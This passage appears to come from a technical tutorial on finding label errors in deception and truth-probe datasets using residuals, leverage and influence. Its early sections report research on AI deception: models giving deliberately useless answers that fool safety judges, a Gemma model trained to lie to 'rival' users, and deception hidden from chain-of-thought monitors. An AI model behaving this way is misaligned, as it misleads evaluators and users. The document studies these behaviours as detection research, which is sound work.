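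Natarajan and colleagues compared probes on MASK questions about known facts. The default instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.374, below chance, while a probe whose training instructions concerned dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. Both were scored on the same rows and labels, so the choice of probe must account for much of the default probe's disagreement with the labels. The better probe was chosen after the fact as the best of many on that dataset, and its score doesn't remove the doubts about MASK's labels.

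### Labels from a language model

Many deception datasets get their labels from an LLM judge, a language model that reads each transcript and classifies it. Different judges can make the same mistakes. When asked for dangerous instructions, some models produce an answer that looks harmful but is deliberately useless. QwQ-32B, for example, described how to make chemicals that don't exist. According to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, such answers fooled every judge tested, including two designed to separate willingness to answer from accuracy.

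A judge's label of "genuinely harmful" would be wrong for these fake answers, and a probe might help detect the error. In three models with about 32 billion parameters, dishonesty probes flagged more than 99 percent of the fake answers and fewer than 5 percent of answers to ordinary requests. But all the fakes came from models told to fake, so the probes may have responded partly to the instruction or the harmful subject. The math experiment makes that less likely, because both groups in it had the same instruction and kind of topic. An expert who confirmed that a flagged recipe was useless would have good reason to change its label.

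Some judges also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Smith and colleagues warn that labeling responses by their written reasoning will count all unspoken deception as honest. A detector that reads the same reasoning will miss the same rows, so its predictions will agree with the wrong labels. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their results. Their chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on models trained to lie, partly because they had selected responses in which the written reasoning revealed the model's belief.

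### From a large residual to a label error

The inference "this residual is large, so the label is wrong" needs five premises:

1. The row has one correct label for the chosen target.
2. The model represents the target correctly in this row.
3. The probe has the features it needs to read that representation in rows of this kind.
4. The probe relies on the target and not on a shortcut, meaning something that merely went along with the target in training.
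5. A label error is more probable than a correct label that happens to be rare at this fitted probability.

Premise 1 fails when a statement is ambiguous, as in the Birmingham example, and premise 2 fails for the Great Wall myth. Premise 3 fails for the correctly labeled Japan row when the probe was trained only on affirmative statements, because such a probe cannot account for the "not."

Premise 4 fails if, for example, every true statement in the training data was also the answer the model had been told to give. The probe may then track obedience instead of truth and still fit the training labels just as well. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work in which instruction-pair probes flagged fiction and harmless role-play, and suggest the probes may pick up a broader difference between factual and creative writing.

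Premise 5 can be put in numbers. Suppose a fraction ε of labels is wrong at random, and let p be the probability that a row's correct label is 1. If its recorded label is 0, the probability that this label is wrong is

εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.98, the result is 0.33, so about two out of three such rows would be correctly labeled despite a Pearson residual of −7.0. With p = 0.999, the result is 0.91. The calculation assumes that the first four premises hold and that the probabilities are accurate. An overconfident probe would make label errors look far more likely than they are.

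Each explanation for a large residual predicts a different pattern. If the model has a false belief, it should give the false answer when asked the question under a neutral prompt. A missing feature usually affects a whole group of similar rows, such as all negated statements, and a shortcut produces large residuals wherever it disagrees with the target. One large residual among similar rows that fit well is more typical of a clerical error, but confirming the error still requires checking the fact, the instruction or the transcript, depending on the target.

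### The CoLA audit

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined labels that didn't match a probe's predictions in CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labeled 1 if grammatical and 0 if not. They were comparing ordinary probes with probes built on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is called a *latent* and ideally stands for one recognizable concept.

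One latent in an autoencoder with about a million latents seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Used alone as a classifier, it had an AUROC of 0.76 against CoLA's labels. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked at sentences that activated it but were labeled "grammatical," many appeared to be ungrammatical. They later found that an ordinary logistic probe led to the same discovery. The five sentences labeled "grammatical" that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical included "Rub the cloth on the baby torn" and "An example of these substances be tobacco." The probe gave these five labels probabilities from 0.067 to 0.110, which correspond to Pearson residuals from 3.7 down to 2.8. Their largest deviance residual is 2.3, so a cut-off of 2.5 on that scale would have missed all five.

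To estimate how common such errors were, Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) to judge 1,000 randomly chosen sentences. The majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25 percent of them. In an earlier check by the dataset's creators, the combined judgments of native English speakers differed from the labels 13 percent of the time.

Kantamneni and colleagues then trained three classifiers on the original labels: an ordinary logistic probe, a probe on 128 latents, and a classifier that used only the grammar latent. They tested each on held-out sentences, treating the vote as the correct answer. Overall, all three were about as accurate as CoLA's own labels. On sentences where the vote contradicts CoLA, the single-latent classifier did best and the ordinary probe did worst by a considerable margin.

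There are only two labels, so agreeing with the vote on a disputed sentence means contradicting CoLA. The ordinary probe's low score therefore means that it often reproduced the disputed labels. It had never seen the labels of those sentences, so it couldn't have memorized individual mistakes. Some of the disputed labels must follow a pattern that the probe learned from other sentences, which suggests that it had partly learned the errors. Such errors get small residuals even when the probe is fitted without the row, so a list of the largest residuals will omit many of them.

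But a pattern can be learnable without being a pattern of errors. CoLA's labels may consistently follow a standard of grammar that differs from the three language models' standard. The models labeled "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" ungrammatical, but it is good English, with the same emphatic word order as "and win she did." Another sentence they labeled ungrammatical contains "what all I said," a construction that is normal in some American dialects. The 25 percent is a rate of disagreement, and it includes some cases where the models' vote was wrong.

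Taking a majority of three helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each judge is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 97 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90 percent when they all make the same errors. Language models learn from much of the same text, so some shared errors are likely. We also can't treat the gap between 25 and 13 percent as extra label errors that the models found, because the two checks used different judges. A panel of linguists ruling on the disputed sentences, without seeing either label, would have been a better test of which side was right.

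### Labels that coincide in training and come apart later

*The Truth Was Never Gone* examines an extreme case of premise 4 in a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. The true bit and the answer the game prescribes are therefore identical on ally rows and opposite on rival rows, so a probe trained only on ally rows could be tracking either.

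The paper's main subject is a version of Gemma-2-9B that learned through reward training to lie to every rival. A probe trained on ally rows to predict the true bit ranked rival rows almost perfectly backwards, with an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. The prescribed answer on rival rows is the opposite of the true bit, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for predicting that answer. When the training data also included rival rows labeled with their true bits, the AUROC for truth was 1.000. The information about truth was therefore present throughout, but the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on ally rows, so a probe fitted only to those rows could learn either one.

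If someone used the ally-trained probe to check the labels of rival rows, the largest residuals would be on correctly labeled rows, and flipping those labels would replace the true bit with the prescribed lie. Good accuracy on ally rows does not show that a probe will work on rival rows. In another experiment, with an instructed Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified held-out ally rows perfectly but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival rows.

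The comparison is limited because the probe trained on both kinds of rows also had about twice as many examples. The prompt also stated the secret bit outright, so that probe may have detected a stored copy of the bit rather than anything the model had worked out.

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind in existing truth and deception probes, using test sets in which truth and a suspected shortcut favor opposite answers. One set tests compliance by asking for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offering two answers, "(13)", which is true but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs below 0.4 on this set, and the exception ranked ordinary role-play answers backwards. Of two further sets, one made false answers more likely than true ones, and the other gave the model a character who privately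 believed something false. Several probes also did poorly on these sets, though others passed.

To fix this, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions with an instruction always to give the factually wrong answer. They supplied both a true and a false reply to each question and labeled the replies by fact, so the false reply was the obedient one. The resulting probe scored 1.000 on all three sets, as expected, since its training data targeted these shortcuts. Its AUROC of 0.976 on answers that all followed a character's prompt is more informative. A probe trained on similar data without the added questions scored 0.885 on those answers and only 0.105 on the compliance set.

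Other shortcuts probably remain. Cooney and colleagues' own probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply to the question "did you lie?" In Gemma 4 31B, it passed all three tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.171 on answers that followed a character's prompt.

When someone cleans a dataset by residual, the correctly labeled rows most at risk of being deleted or flipped are those where the true answer differs from the one a shortcut would predict. If a truth dataset contains a thousand rows in which the true answer is also the obedient one, and five in which it is not, the probe can fit the thousand by tracking obedience. The five will then have large residuals even though their labels are correct. Deleting or flipping them would remove the only evidence in the dataset that distinguishes truth from obedience.

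## Leverage: when the activation lies far from the rest

A residual doesn't show whether a row's activation resembles the others. The five rows in which truth and obedience differ could have the same residuals as five mislabeled statements from the middle of the dataset. To tell them apart, we need to measure how unusual x is, and the standard measure is leverage. Statisticians first worked it out for linear regression, where the formula is exact, and Pregibon later adapted it to logistic regression.

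### The hat matrix in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a numerical outcome y by choosing the weights that minimize the sum of squared raw residuals. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per example and one column per coordinate. The fitted values are then

ŷ = Hy, where H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′.

Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the outcomes, and the hat matrix H contains the weights. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit John Tukey with the name, which comes from H converting y into ŷ ("y-hat"). A row's leverage h is its entry on the diagonal of H, the weight of its own outcome in its own fitted value. If h = 0.9 and the row's outcome rises by 1, its fitted value rises by 0.9. In linear regression H depends only on the inputs, so a row has the same leverage whatever its outcome.

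For a straight line with a constant, the formula reduces to

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_k − x̄)²,

where n is the number of rows. Five points at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 have leverages of 0.30, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.98. The line follows the last point almost completely, because that point has no neighbors to hold the line in place. Leverage can't exceed 1, and a row that reaches 1 has a fitted value equal to its outcome, whatever that outcome is. Hoaglin and Welsch describe this as the model dedicating a parameter to that one row.

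With one or two inputs, a plot shows which rows lie far from the rest. Leverage becomes useful when a row is unusual only in its combination of values. Hoaglin and Welsch give an example in which they predict the strength of ten wooden beams from density (specific gravity) and moisture. The lighter beams were mostly the wetter ones, but beam 4 was both light and dry. Neither of its values was the most extreme in the data, yet its leverage of 0.60 was the highest of the ten. Hoaglin and Welsch add that without beam 4 it would be considerably harder to distinguish the two inputs. Similarly, a prompt in which truth and obedience differ helps a probe distinguish the two.

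### Where "two or three times the average" comes from

The leverages in a linear regression add up to p, the number of fitted coefficients including the constant, if no column of X is redundant. In the five-point example they add up to 2, for a slope and a constant. The average leverage is therefore p/n. Hoaglin and Welsch recommend a closer look at any row above 2p/n, but they justify the factor of 2 only by experience. SAS's *Fit Analyses* (2007) attributes the same cut-off to a 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch. *Methods and formulas for diagnostic measures in Fit General Linear Model*, from the statistics package Minitab, flags rows above 3p/n or 0.99, whichever is smaller.

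The share of rows these rules flag depends heavily on p. If the inputs follow a normal distribution and n is 1,000, a model with a constant and two inputs has about 8 percent of ordinary rows above 2p/n. With fifty inputs, fewer than 1 in 10,000 exceed it, because a sum over many coordinates varies less relative to its average. For a probe with 4,096 weights and 1,496 rows, 2p/n is 5.5, which is above the maximum possible leverage of 1.

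### Pregibon's weighted form

No hat matrix can turn a probe's labels into its fitted probabilities, as Breheny, in *Logistic regression*, notes, because those probabilities aren't a linear function of the labels. Pregibon's version comes from the way software usually fits a logistic regression, as a series of weighted linear regressions in which each row has the weight p̂(1 − p̂). Rodríguez gives the hat matrix of the last one as

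H = W^½ X(X′WX)⁻¹X′W^½,

where W is the diagonal matrix of those weights. The diagonal of H again holds the leverages, and each one is a product of two factors:

h = p̂(1 − p̂) · b, with b = x′(X′WX)⁻¹x.

The factor b is the row's *design distance*. It is large when x points in a direction where the other rows, weighted by p̂(1 − p̂), have little spread. For a probe with an L2 penalty, the inverse becomes (X′WX + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

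Both numbers measure the effect of changing a row's own label. At the minimum of the penalized loss, the weights w satisfy X′(y − p̂) = λw. Suppose one row's label could rise by a tiny amount δ instead of flipping from 0 to 1. To keep the equation true, w has to change by (X′WX + λI)⁻¹xδ. The row's logit then changes by bδ, and its fitted probability by p̂(1 − p̂)bδ, which is hδ. Leverage is therefore the rate at which a row's fitted probability changes with its own label. A real relabeling changes y by a whole unit, so hδ only approximates the resulting change in fitted probability.

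Without a penalty, the weighted leverages also add up to the number of fitted coefficients. With one, they add up to

Σh = Σ s_j / (s_j + λ),

where the s_j are the eigenvalues of X′WX, meaning the weighted sums of squares of the activations along d perpendicular directions. With three directions whose sums of squares are 100, 10 and 1, and λ = 10, the total is 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.09 = 1.5 instead of 3. A direction with far more spread than λ counts as almost one full coefficient, and a direction with far less counts as almost none. Statisticians call the total the *effective number of coefficients*. If it replaces p, the rule of two or three times the average still makes sense for a penalized probe, even one with more coordinates than rows, for which X′WX has no inverse.

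### Confident predictions have low leverage

The factor p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.25 at p̂ = 0.5, 0.09 at p̂ = 0.9 and 0.02 at p̂ = 0.98. Two rows with the same design distance can therefore have very different leverages. For b = 3:

| Logit | Fitted probability | p̂(1 − p̂) | Leverage when b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.007 |

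Hosmer and Lemeshow drew attention to this effect. Citing them, SAS warns that when a fitted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9, leverage may shrink so much that it no longer indicates how far out a row lies. Newsom (2025) points out in *Diagnostics* that statistics computed from leverage, such as those for the effect of deleting a row, also change at these extremes.

The effect is strongest for rows that are far out along the probe's direction. Multiplying a row's activation vector by a growing factor t, with the other rows and the probe's weights fixed, increases its squared length as t², but p̂(1 − p̂) falls roughly as e^(−t|η|), where η is the row's logit before scaling. The exponential decay eventually outweighs the quadratic growth. If the probe has no constant, leverage peaks when the logit reaches about 2.4 in absolute value, then declines towards zero. The row furthest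 from the others could therefore have the lowest leverage in the dataset.

Leverage still correctly measures pull in this case, because near 0 or 1 even a large change in the logit barely moves the probability. It fails only as a measure of distance, so the University of Vermont's course reading, *Diagnostics for Logistic Regression*, recommends b for finding unusual inputs. A cut-off on h alone mostly selects rows with uncertain predictions, whereas b can also pick out a distant row with a confident prediction.

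### Other measures of distance, and when each misleads

The simplest alternative is the length of the activation vector, or its *norm*. After centering, this is the distance from the average row. It measures distance on the same scale in every direction, so a few coordinates with a large spread can determine the whole ranking.

The *Mahalanobis distance* D measures distance relative to the spread of the data in each direction:

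D² = (x − x̄)′S⁻¹(x − x̄),

where x̄ is the average row and S is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. In a linear regression with a constant, it carries the same information as leverage, because h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1). In a logistic regression the two differ, because D ignores both the labels and the probe, while h and b depend on the fitted probabilities. Like leverage without a penalty, D needs more rows than coordinates.

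A *robust* Mahalanobis distance uses x̄ and S computed from the most tightly packed part of the data, often about half of it, so that outliers can't distort them. SAS's *The ROBUSTREG Procedure* uses these distances to flag unusual inputs and the residuals of a robust regression to flag vertical outliers.

| Measure | Misleading case |
|---|---|
| Norm | A row has ordinary values in an unusual combination, like beam 4, so its length is ordinary. |
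| Leverage h | A row lies far out along the probe direction, so its leverage is close to zero. |
| Design distance b | The probe classifies a large group of similar rows very confidently, so each of them appears isolated. |
| Classical Mahalanobis distance | A small group of similar outliers inflates S, which makes the group look ordinary. |
| Robust Mahalanobis distance | A large minority in another format appears extreme, although the dataset has plenty of examples of it. |

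The weights in X′WX can make b large even for a row with many neighbors. Suppose 500 rows of computer code share a feature that no other row has, and the probe gives each of them a probability of 0.999 or 0.001 of being true. Each row has a weight of about 0.001, so the group's total weight is about 0.5. Without a penalty, b is then at least about 1/0.5 = 2 for each row, despite its 499 neighbors. If the probe were unsure about the same rows, with p̂ = 0.5, the lower limit would be 0.008. A large b with an extreme p̂ is therefore a reason to check a distance that doesn't depend on the probe.

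Another weakness of the classical Mahalanobis distance is a form of masking. If a dataset contains r identical rows, none of them can have a linear leverage above 1/r, because each leverage h equals the sum of the squares in its row of H, and r of those squares equal h², so h is at least rh². Suppose 1,000 rows with fifty coordinates include twenty copies of the Icelandic sentence about Paris. Each copy has a leverage of at most 0.05, however far Icelandic activations lie from the rest, whereas a single copy could have a leverage close to 1. The average leverage is 0.051, so each of the twenty copies looks slightly less unusual than an average row, and the same is true by D.

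The robust distance would flag the twenty copies, but it would also flag groups that need no attention. If 700 of the 1,000 rows were English statements and 300 were Spanish translations, the most tightly packed half would probably be entirely English. All 300 Spanish rows could then receive very large distances, even though 300 examples may be enough for the probe to learn from.

Mahoney (2011) observes in *Randomized algorithms for matrices and data* that high leverage often points to very small clusters in noisy data. Grouping the most distant rows by similarity is more informative than reading them one at a time, because rows that cluster together are more likely to share a cause.

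### Very large activations at a few tokens

Some unusual activations have little to do with what a text says. In many language models, a few tokens have *massive activations*, which are values in a few coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested every item in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98 percent of the items produced massive activations as the first token of a text, but they rarely did so in later positions. Most of the tokens that have massive activations in later positions are delimiters, such as periods and line breaks.

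These tokens also tend to be *attention sinks*, which receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention. In the models that *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines, the sinks include first tokens, periods, commas, and common words such as "the" and "of".

A massive activation affects leverage only if some rows have one and others don't. A probe for *cities* reads the final period, which is a delimiter. If every final period in the dataset had a massive activation of the same size, no row would stand out for that reason. But suppose the model produced one only at the first period in a text. In the statement "The city of St. Louis is in the United States." the first period is the one in the abbreviation "St.", so the final period would lack the large values that nearly every other row has, and the statement's activation would be very unusual.

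Reading activations from a middle layer doesn't avoid the problem. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that massive activations appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the thirty-first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that they emerge abruptly within one layer. A set of prompts could therefore have no extreme rows at one layer and several at the next.

The size of massive activations also depends on the model's design. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models and found that an extra normalization step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. They attribute massive activations to certain early blocks that amplify their inputs, but the mechanism isn't settled. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), the basis of an earlier explanation holds in only a few models.

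Even where no single token dominates, a few coordinates can account for most of the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no higher than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90 percent of the variance there, while in models without them it took hundreds. In the first group, ranking activations by norm would be close to ranking them along those one or two directions, whether or not the directions relate to truth. The low figure for Llama-3-8B is surprising, since Sun and colleagues found massive activations at the first token of that model for 99.8 percent of its vocabulary. Perhaps the two studies measured different token positions.

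An activation's norm alone is weak evidence that a row is relevant to the label. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models. Probes given only the norm performed close to chance, while probes given only the direction did about as well as probes on the raw activations. They also found that norms vary much more from text to text in Gemma than in most Llama and Qwen models, so a norm that would be extreme in a Llama dataset could be common in a Gemma one.

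### Prompt length, language and format

Averaging activations over tokens can make short prompts look extreme even if their contents are ordinary. Suppose a coordinate is 8,000 at the first token and close to 0 everywhere else. Its average is about 400 over a 20-token prompt and about 100 over an 80-token prompt. Aparin and Gaintseva saw a related effect when they pooled the norms of prompt tokens. The first few positions strongly affected the variation, and adding more tokens diluted their effect. Natarajan and colleagues average only over the model's response, which excludes the first token of the prompt but may still include periods and commas.

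Prompt length and format can also correlate with the label. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares probes for whether a model is being tested with simple classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens. These features can also help explain high leverage. If b correlates strongly with the number of tokens, the most distant rows may be just the shortest or longest prompts.

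A lone row in another language or format, such as the Icelandic statement, should also have a large b. Distance doesn't distinguish such a row from a short prompt in an averaged dataset, or show whether the row's label fits the pattern of the others. To find the cause, a researcher needs each row's language, format, length and source dataset, and the exact token the probe read.

### Extraction mistakes

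An activation can also be unusual because it came from the wrong token. Input to a chat model normally follows a *chat template*, which surrounds each message with markers for who is speaking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies the template and then uses the activation at the prompt's final token. If a script failed to apply the template to twenty prompts, they would end in a word or punctuation mark, while the others would end in a template marker. All twenty activations could then be far from the rest, even though their text and labels were correct.

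Another common mistake is to read the first position instead of the last, for instance because the code mishandles padding tokens. The first token's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so if this happens to twenty prompts that begin with the same token, their vectors are identical, probably with massive activations. As with the Icelandic copies, their number limits their leverage, so searching for exact duplicates would be more reliable than a cut-off on h. If the mistake affects every row, all the vectors are identical, no row is unusual, and the probe can't learn anything about the label.

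The software may also return a different vector from the one the researcher expects. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this problem in the last block of Pythia, a family of openly available models. The usual option for saving activations returned the vector after a final normalization step, while the paper's intervention changed the vector before that step. If half of a probe dataset came from each source, the rows would form two separate groups. If all of it came from the wrong source, the rows would be consistent with one another, and no measure of distance within the dataset would reveal the mistake.

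Smaller errors can go unnoticed too. In *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models*, McWilliams, Krummenacher and colleagues (2014) found that adding random noise to the inputs of some rows in a linear regression made only a small difference in leverage between those rows and the clean ones. Ordinary leverage values therefore don't guarantee that the activations are correct.

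### Centering, standardization and length scaling

Preprocessing can change which rows are unusual. *Centering* subtracts the average from each coordinate. It has no effect on h or b if the probe has an unpenalized constant, because the constant absorbs the shift. Without a constant, both measure distance from zero, so centering matters. For example, in a linear regression with no constant and one coordinate that has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1, a row with a value of 1,010 is ten standard deviations from the mean. Its leverage is 100 times the average with centering, but only 1.02 times the average without it. Marks and Tegmark omit the constant but center their data, so their probes avoid this problem.

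*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that most earlier work trained probes on raw activations instead of standardized ones, and that standardizing doesn't affect whether a probe with a constant can separate the classes perfectly. Without a penalty, standardizing doesn't affect leverage or the Mahalanobis distance either, because both already measure distance relative to the spread of the activations. With a penalty, it can reverse the ranking of rows.

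Suppose 1,000 rows have two uncorrelated, centered coordinates, A with a standard deviation of 100 and B with a standard deviation of 0.01. Let λ = 10 and p̂(1 − p̂) = 0.1 for every row. One row is ten standard deviations from the mean on A only, and another is equally far out on B only.

| | b of the row unusual on A | b of the row unusual on B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Standardized activations | 0.91 | 0.91 |

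On raw activations, the penalty gives almost no leverage to the row that is unusual only on B. The raw ranking applies to a probe fitted to raw activations, but not to one fitted to standardized activations. Leverage should always be computed from activations preprocessed in the same way as those used to fit the probe.

A massive activation is still an outlier after standardization. If one row in 1,000 has a huge value in a coordinate where all the others are equal, its standardized value is 31.6, however large the original was, because the row also inflates the standard deviation. Any ordinary differences between the other rows on that coordinate would shrink almost to nothing. Held-out rows have no such limit when they are standardized using only the training rows, as in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). If only a held-out row has a massive activation, the training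 standard deviation is small and the standardized value can be in the thousands.

Dividing each activation vector by its own length has a different effect because every row gets a different divisor. Rows that were unusual only in length become ordinary, and Aparin and Gaintseva's results suggest that a probe for truthfulness would lose little accuracy. But rows with massive activations remain unusual. A few enormous coordinates determine nearly all of such a vector's length, so the division shrinks its other coordinates towards zero. Sun and colleagues found that after this kind of scaling, different tokens with massive activations have almost identical vectors. A few such rows would form a tight cluster far from the ordinary rows and retain very little information about whether each statement was true.

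## How residual and leverage combine in a single row

A researcher needs both a row's residual and its distance from the other rows to tell a wrong label from a rare example. The residual can be small or large, and the activation can be ordinary or unusual, so there are four kinds of row.

| Kind of row | Activation | Residual | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary row | ordinary | small | "The city of Baghdad is in China," labeled 0 |
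| Vertical outlier | ordinary | large | "The city of Paris is in France," labeled 0 |
| Good leverage point | unusual | small | the Icelandic sentence about Paris, labeled 1 |
| Bad leverage point | unusual | large | the same Icelandic sentence, labeled 0 |

The last two examples assume that the probe gives the Icelandic sentence a high probability of being true.

A leverage point is "good" or "bad" depending on whether its label fits the pattern of the other rows, not whether the label is correct. "The city of Paris is not in Japan," correctly labeled 1, is a bad leverage point for a probe that has only learned which names belong together. If the same sentence were mislabeled 0, its residual would be small and it would count as a good leverage point. A researcher can therefore use the four kinds to decide what to check in a row, but not to determine whether its label is right.

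### The outlier map

*Cities* has too many dimensions to plot directly, but each row can be plotted using two numbers. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) credits Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990) with the *outlier map*, which plots each row's residual against the distance of its inputs from the rest. Both the residual and the distance come from robust fits, which follow the majority of the data. SAS's *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance* gives the usual cutoffs, which are ±2.5 for residuals and, for distances, a limit that about 1 in 40 rows would exceed if the inputs were normally distributed.

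Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, apply the map to 47 stars in one cluster, predicting the log of each star's light intensity from the log of its surface temperature. Most of the stars lie along an upward-sloping band, but four giant stars are far from it. They pull the ordinary regression line so strongly that it slopes downward, and their residuals from that line are no larger than those of some stars in the band. A robust line follows the band, so the giants have large residuals from it, and the map shows all four as bad leverage points. Their measurements are correct, but they belong to a different population of stars. A fifth star is a leverage point but "only slightly bad," so the boundaries between the four kinds of points are gradual.

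For a probe, the design distance b is a better horizontal axis than the leverage h, because h can make the most distant row look like the least unusual one. In the finger data that Pregibon analyzed, test 32 had a recorded rate of air intake of 0.03, while the next lowest rate was 0.40. The model predicted the outcome with near certainty, so the test's leverage was 0.000022, the lowest of all 39. Dividing the leverage by p̂(1 − p̂) gives a design distance of about 41, and no other test exceeds 9.

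*Class maps for visualizing classification results* (Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2020) adapts the outlier map to classifiers, including logistic regression. With two classes, the vertical axis is |y − p̂|, the size of the raw residual. The horizontal axis, *farness*, is the estimated probability that a random member of the row's labeled class lies closer to that class than the row does. Unlike b, farness depends on the label, so the mislabeled Paris row would be compared with the false statements and could have high farness even though its activation is ordinary.

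This puts mislabeled cases and true outliers in the same corner of the plot. In an example from *Robust discriminant analysis* (2024), both appear at the top right, where residual and farness are large. Raymaekers and colleagues distinguish them by drawing a black border around any point that is far from every class. The Paris row would have no border, because it lies close to the true statements, but the Icelandic row probably would.

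Such points are easier to identify in image data. In a set of handwritten digits, Raymaekers and colleagues found that their classifier assigned 306 of 6,742 images of the digit 1 to other digits, and all 306 had high farness. It classified 104 of them as 2s. Most of these were correctly labeled 1s written in a rare style, with a horizontal line at the bottom. *Silhouettes and quasi residual plots for neural nets and tree-based classifiers* (2021) uses the same kind of plot to find a frog labeled as a cat, as well as two correctly classified cat pictures that were far from every class because other objects dominated the images.

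### Influence as a product

A row's *influence* is how much the fitted probe changes when the row is removed. Refitting the probe once per row would be slow, but quantities from the original fit give a good approximation. R. Dennis Cook introduced the measure for linear regression in 1977, and Pregibon adapted it to logistic regression.

Let A stand for X′WX + λI. At the fitted weights, X′(y − p̂) = λw. Removing a row takes x(y − p̂) away from the left side, so the weights have to move to restore the balance. One step of the usual fitting procedure changes them by

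Δw = −A⁻¹x(y − p̂) / (1 − h).

The division by 1 − h accounts for the row's own contribution to A, which disappears with the row. To express the change as a single number, we use A to weight it:

Δw′AΔw = (y − p̂)² · x′A⁻¹x / (1 − h)² = (y − p̂)²b / (1 − h)².

The same number follows from the Pearson residual and the leverage. Since r² = (y − p̂)² / (p̂(1 − p̂)) and h = p̂(1 − p̂)b, the factor p̂(1 − p̂) cancels when we multiply them:

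influence = r²h / (1 − h)² = (y − p̂)²b / (1 − h)².

Influence multiplies the label's misfit, (y − p̂)², by the activation's distance, b, so a high value doesn't show whether the label or the activation caused it. Dividing by (1 − h)² further raises the influence of high-leverage rows.

Without a penalty, influence is the sum, over all rows, of the squared change in each row's logit, weighted by p̂(1 − p̂). Cook's original measure also divides this sum by the number of coefficients. This leaves the ranking unchanged but would make every value about 4,000 times smaller for a probe with 4,096 weights, so a cut-off for one version can't be used for the other.

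### Four rows at the same logit

Suppose four rows all have a logit of 3, so that p̂ = 0.953 and p̂(1 − p̂) = 0.045. Two have b = 0.1 and two have b = 4, and one row of each pair has a label that differs from the probe's prediction.

| Kind of row | Label | b | h | Pearson residual | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary row | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.22 | 0.0002 |
| Vertical outlier | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0045 | −4.5 | 0.092 |
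| Good leverage point | 1 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.013 |
| Bad leverage point | 0 | 4 | 0.18 | −4.5 | 5.4 |

At either distance, the contradicting label has about 400 times the influence of the fitting one. With either label, the distant row has about 59 times the influence of the near one. If the dataset had 1,000 rows, all with logits of 3 or −3, removing the bad leverage point, which has the largest influence, would change a typical logit by about 0.35, compared with 0.05 for the vertical outlier.

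The vertical outlier has more influence than the good leverage point here, but at other distances the order can reverse or the two can be equal. A row with the fitting label and b = 10.8 would have an influence of about 0.09, practically the same as the vertical outlier's. A researcher who saw only that number could not tell whether to check the label or look for an unusual prompt.

In the finger data, tests 4 and 18 have influences of 1.29 and 0.98, and no other test exceeds about 0.20. Most of that influence comes from their large Pearson residuals, 3.5 and 2.9, since their leverages, 0.087 and 0.095, are close to the average of 0.077. Test 31 has the highest leverage, 0.25, but an influence of only 0.17, because the model fits its outcome fairly well.

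### What bad leverage points do to the slope

In linear regression, one sufficiently extreme outlier can make a fitted slope arbitrarily large. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that logistic regression fails in the opposite way, with outliers shrinking the weights toward zero. Their first theorem assumes that the two classes overlap, so that the original fit has finite weights. The weights then stay below a limit wherever we add outliers, and that limit depends only on the original data and the number of outliers.

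The proof compares the fit with a probe whose weights are all zero, which gives every row a probability of 0.5 and a loss of log 2. The total loss for n original rows and m outliers is then (n + m) log 2. Since the classes overlap, any direction for the weights leaves at least one original row on the wrong side. If the weights are large enough, the loss from that row alone exceeds (n + m) log 2, so such weights can't be the best fit.

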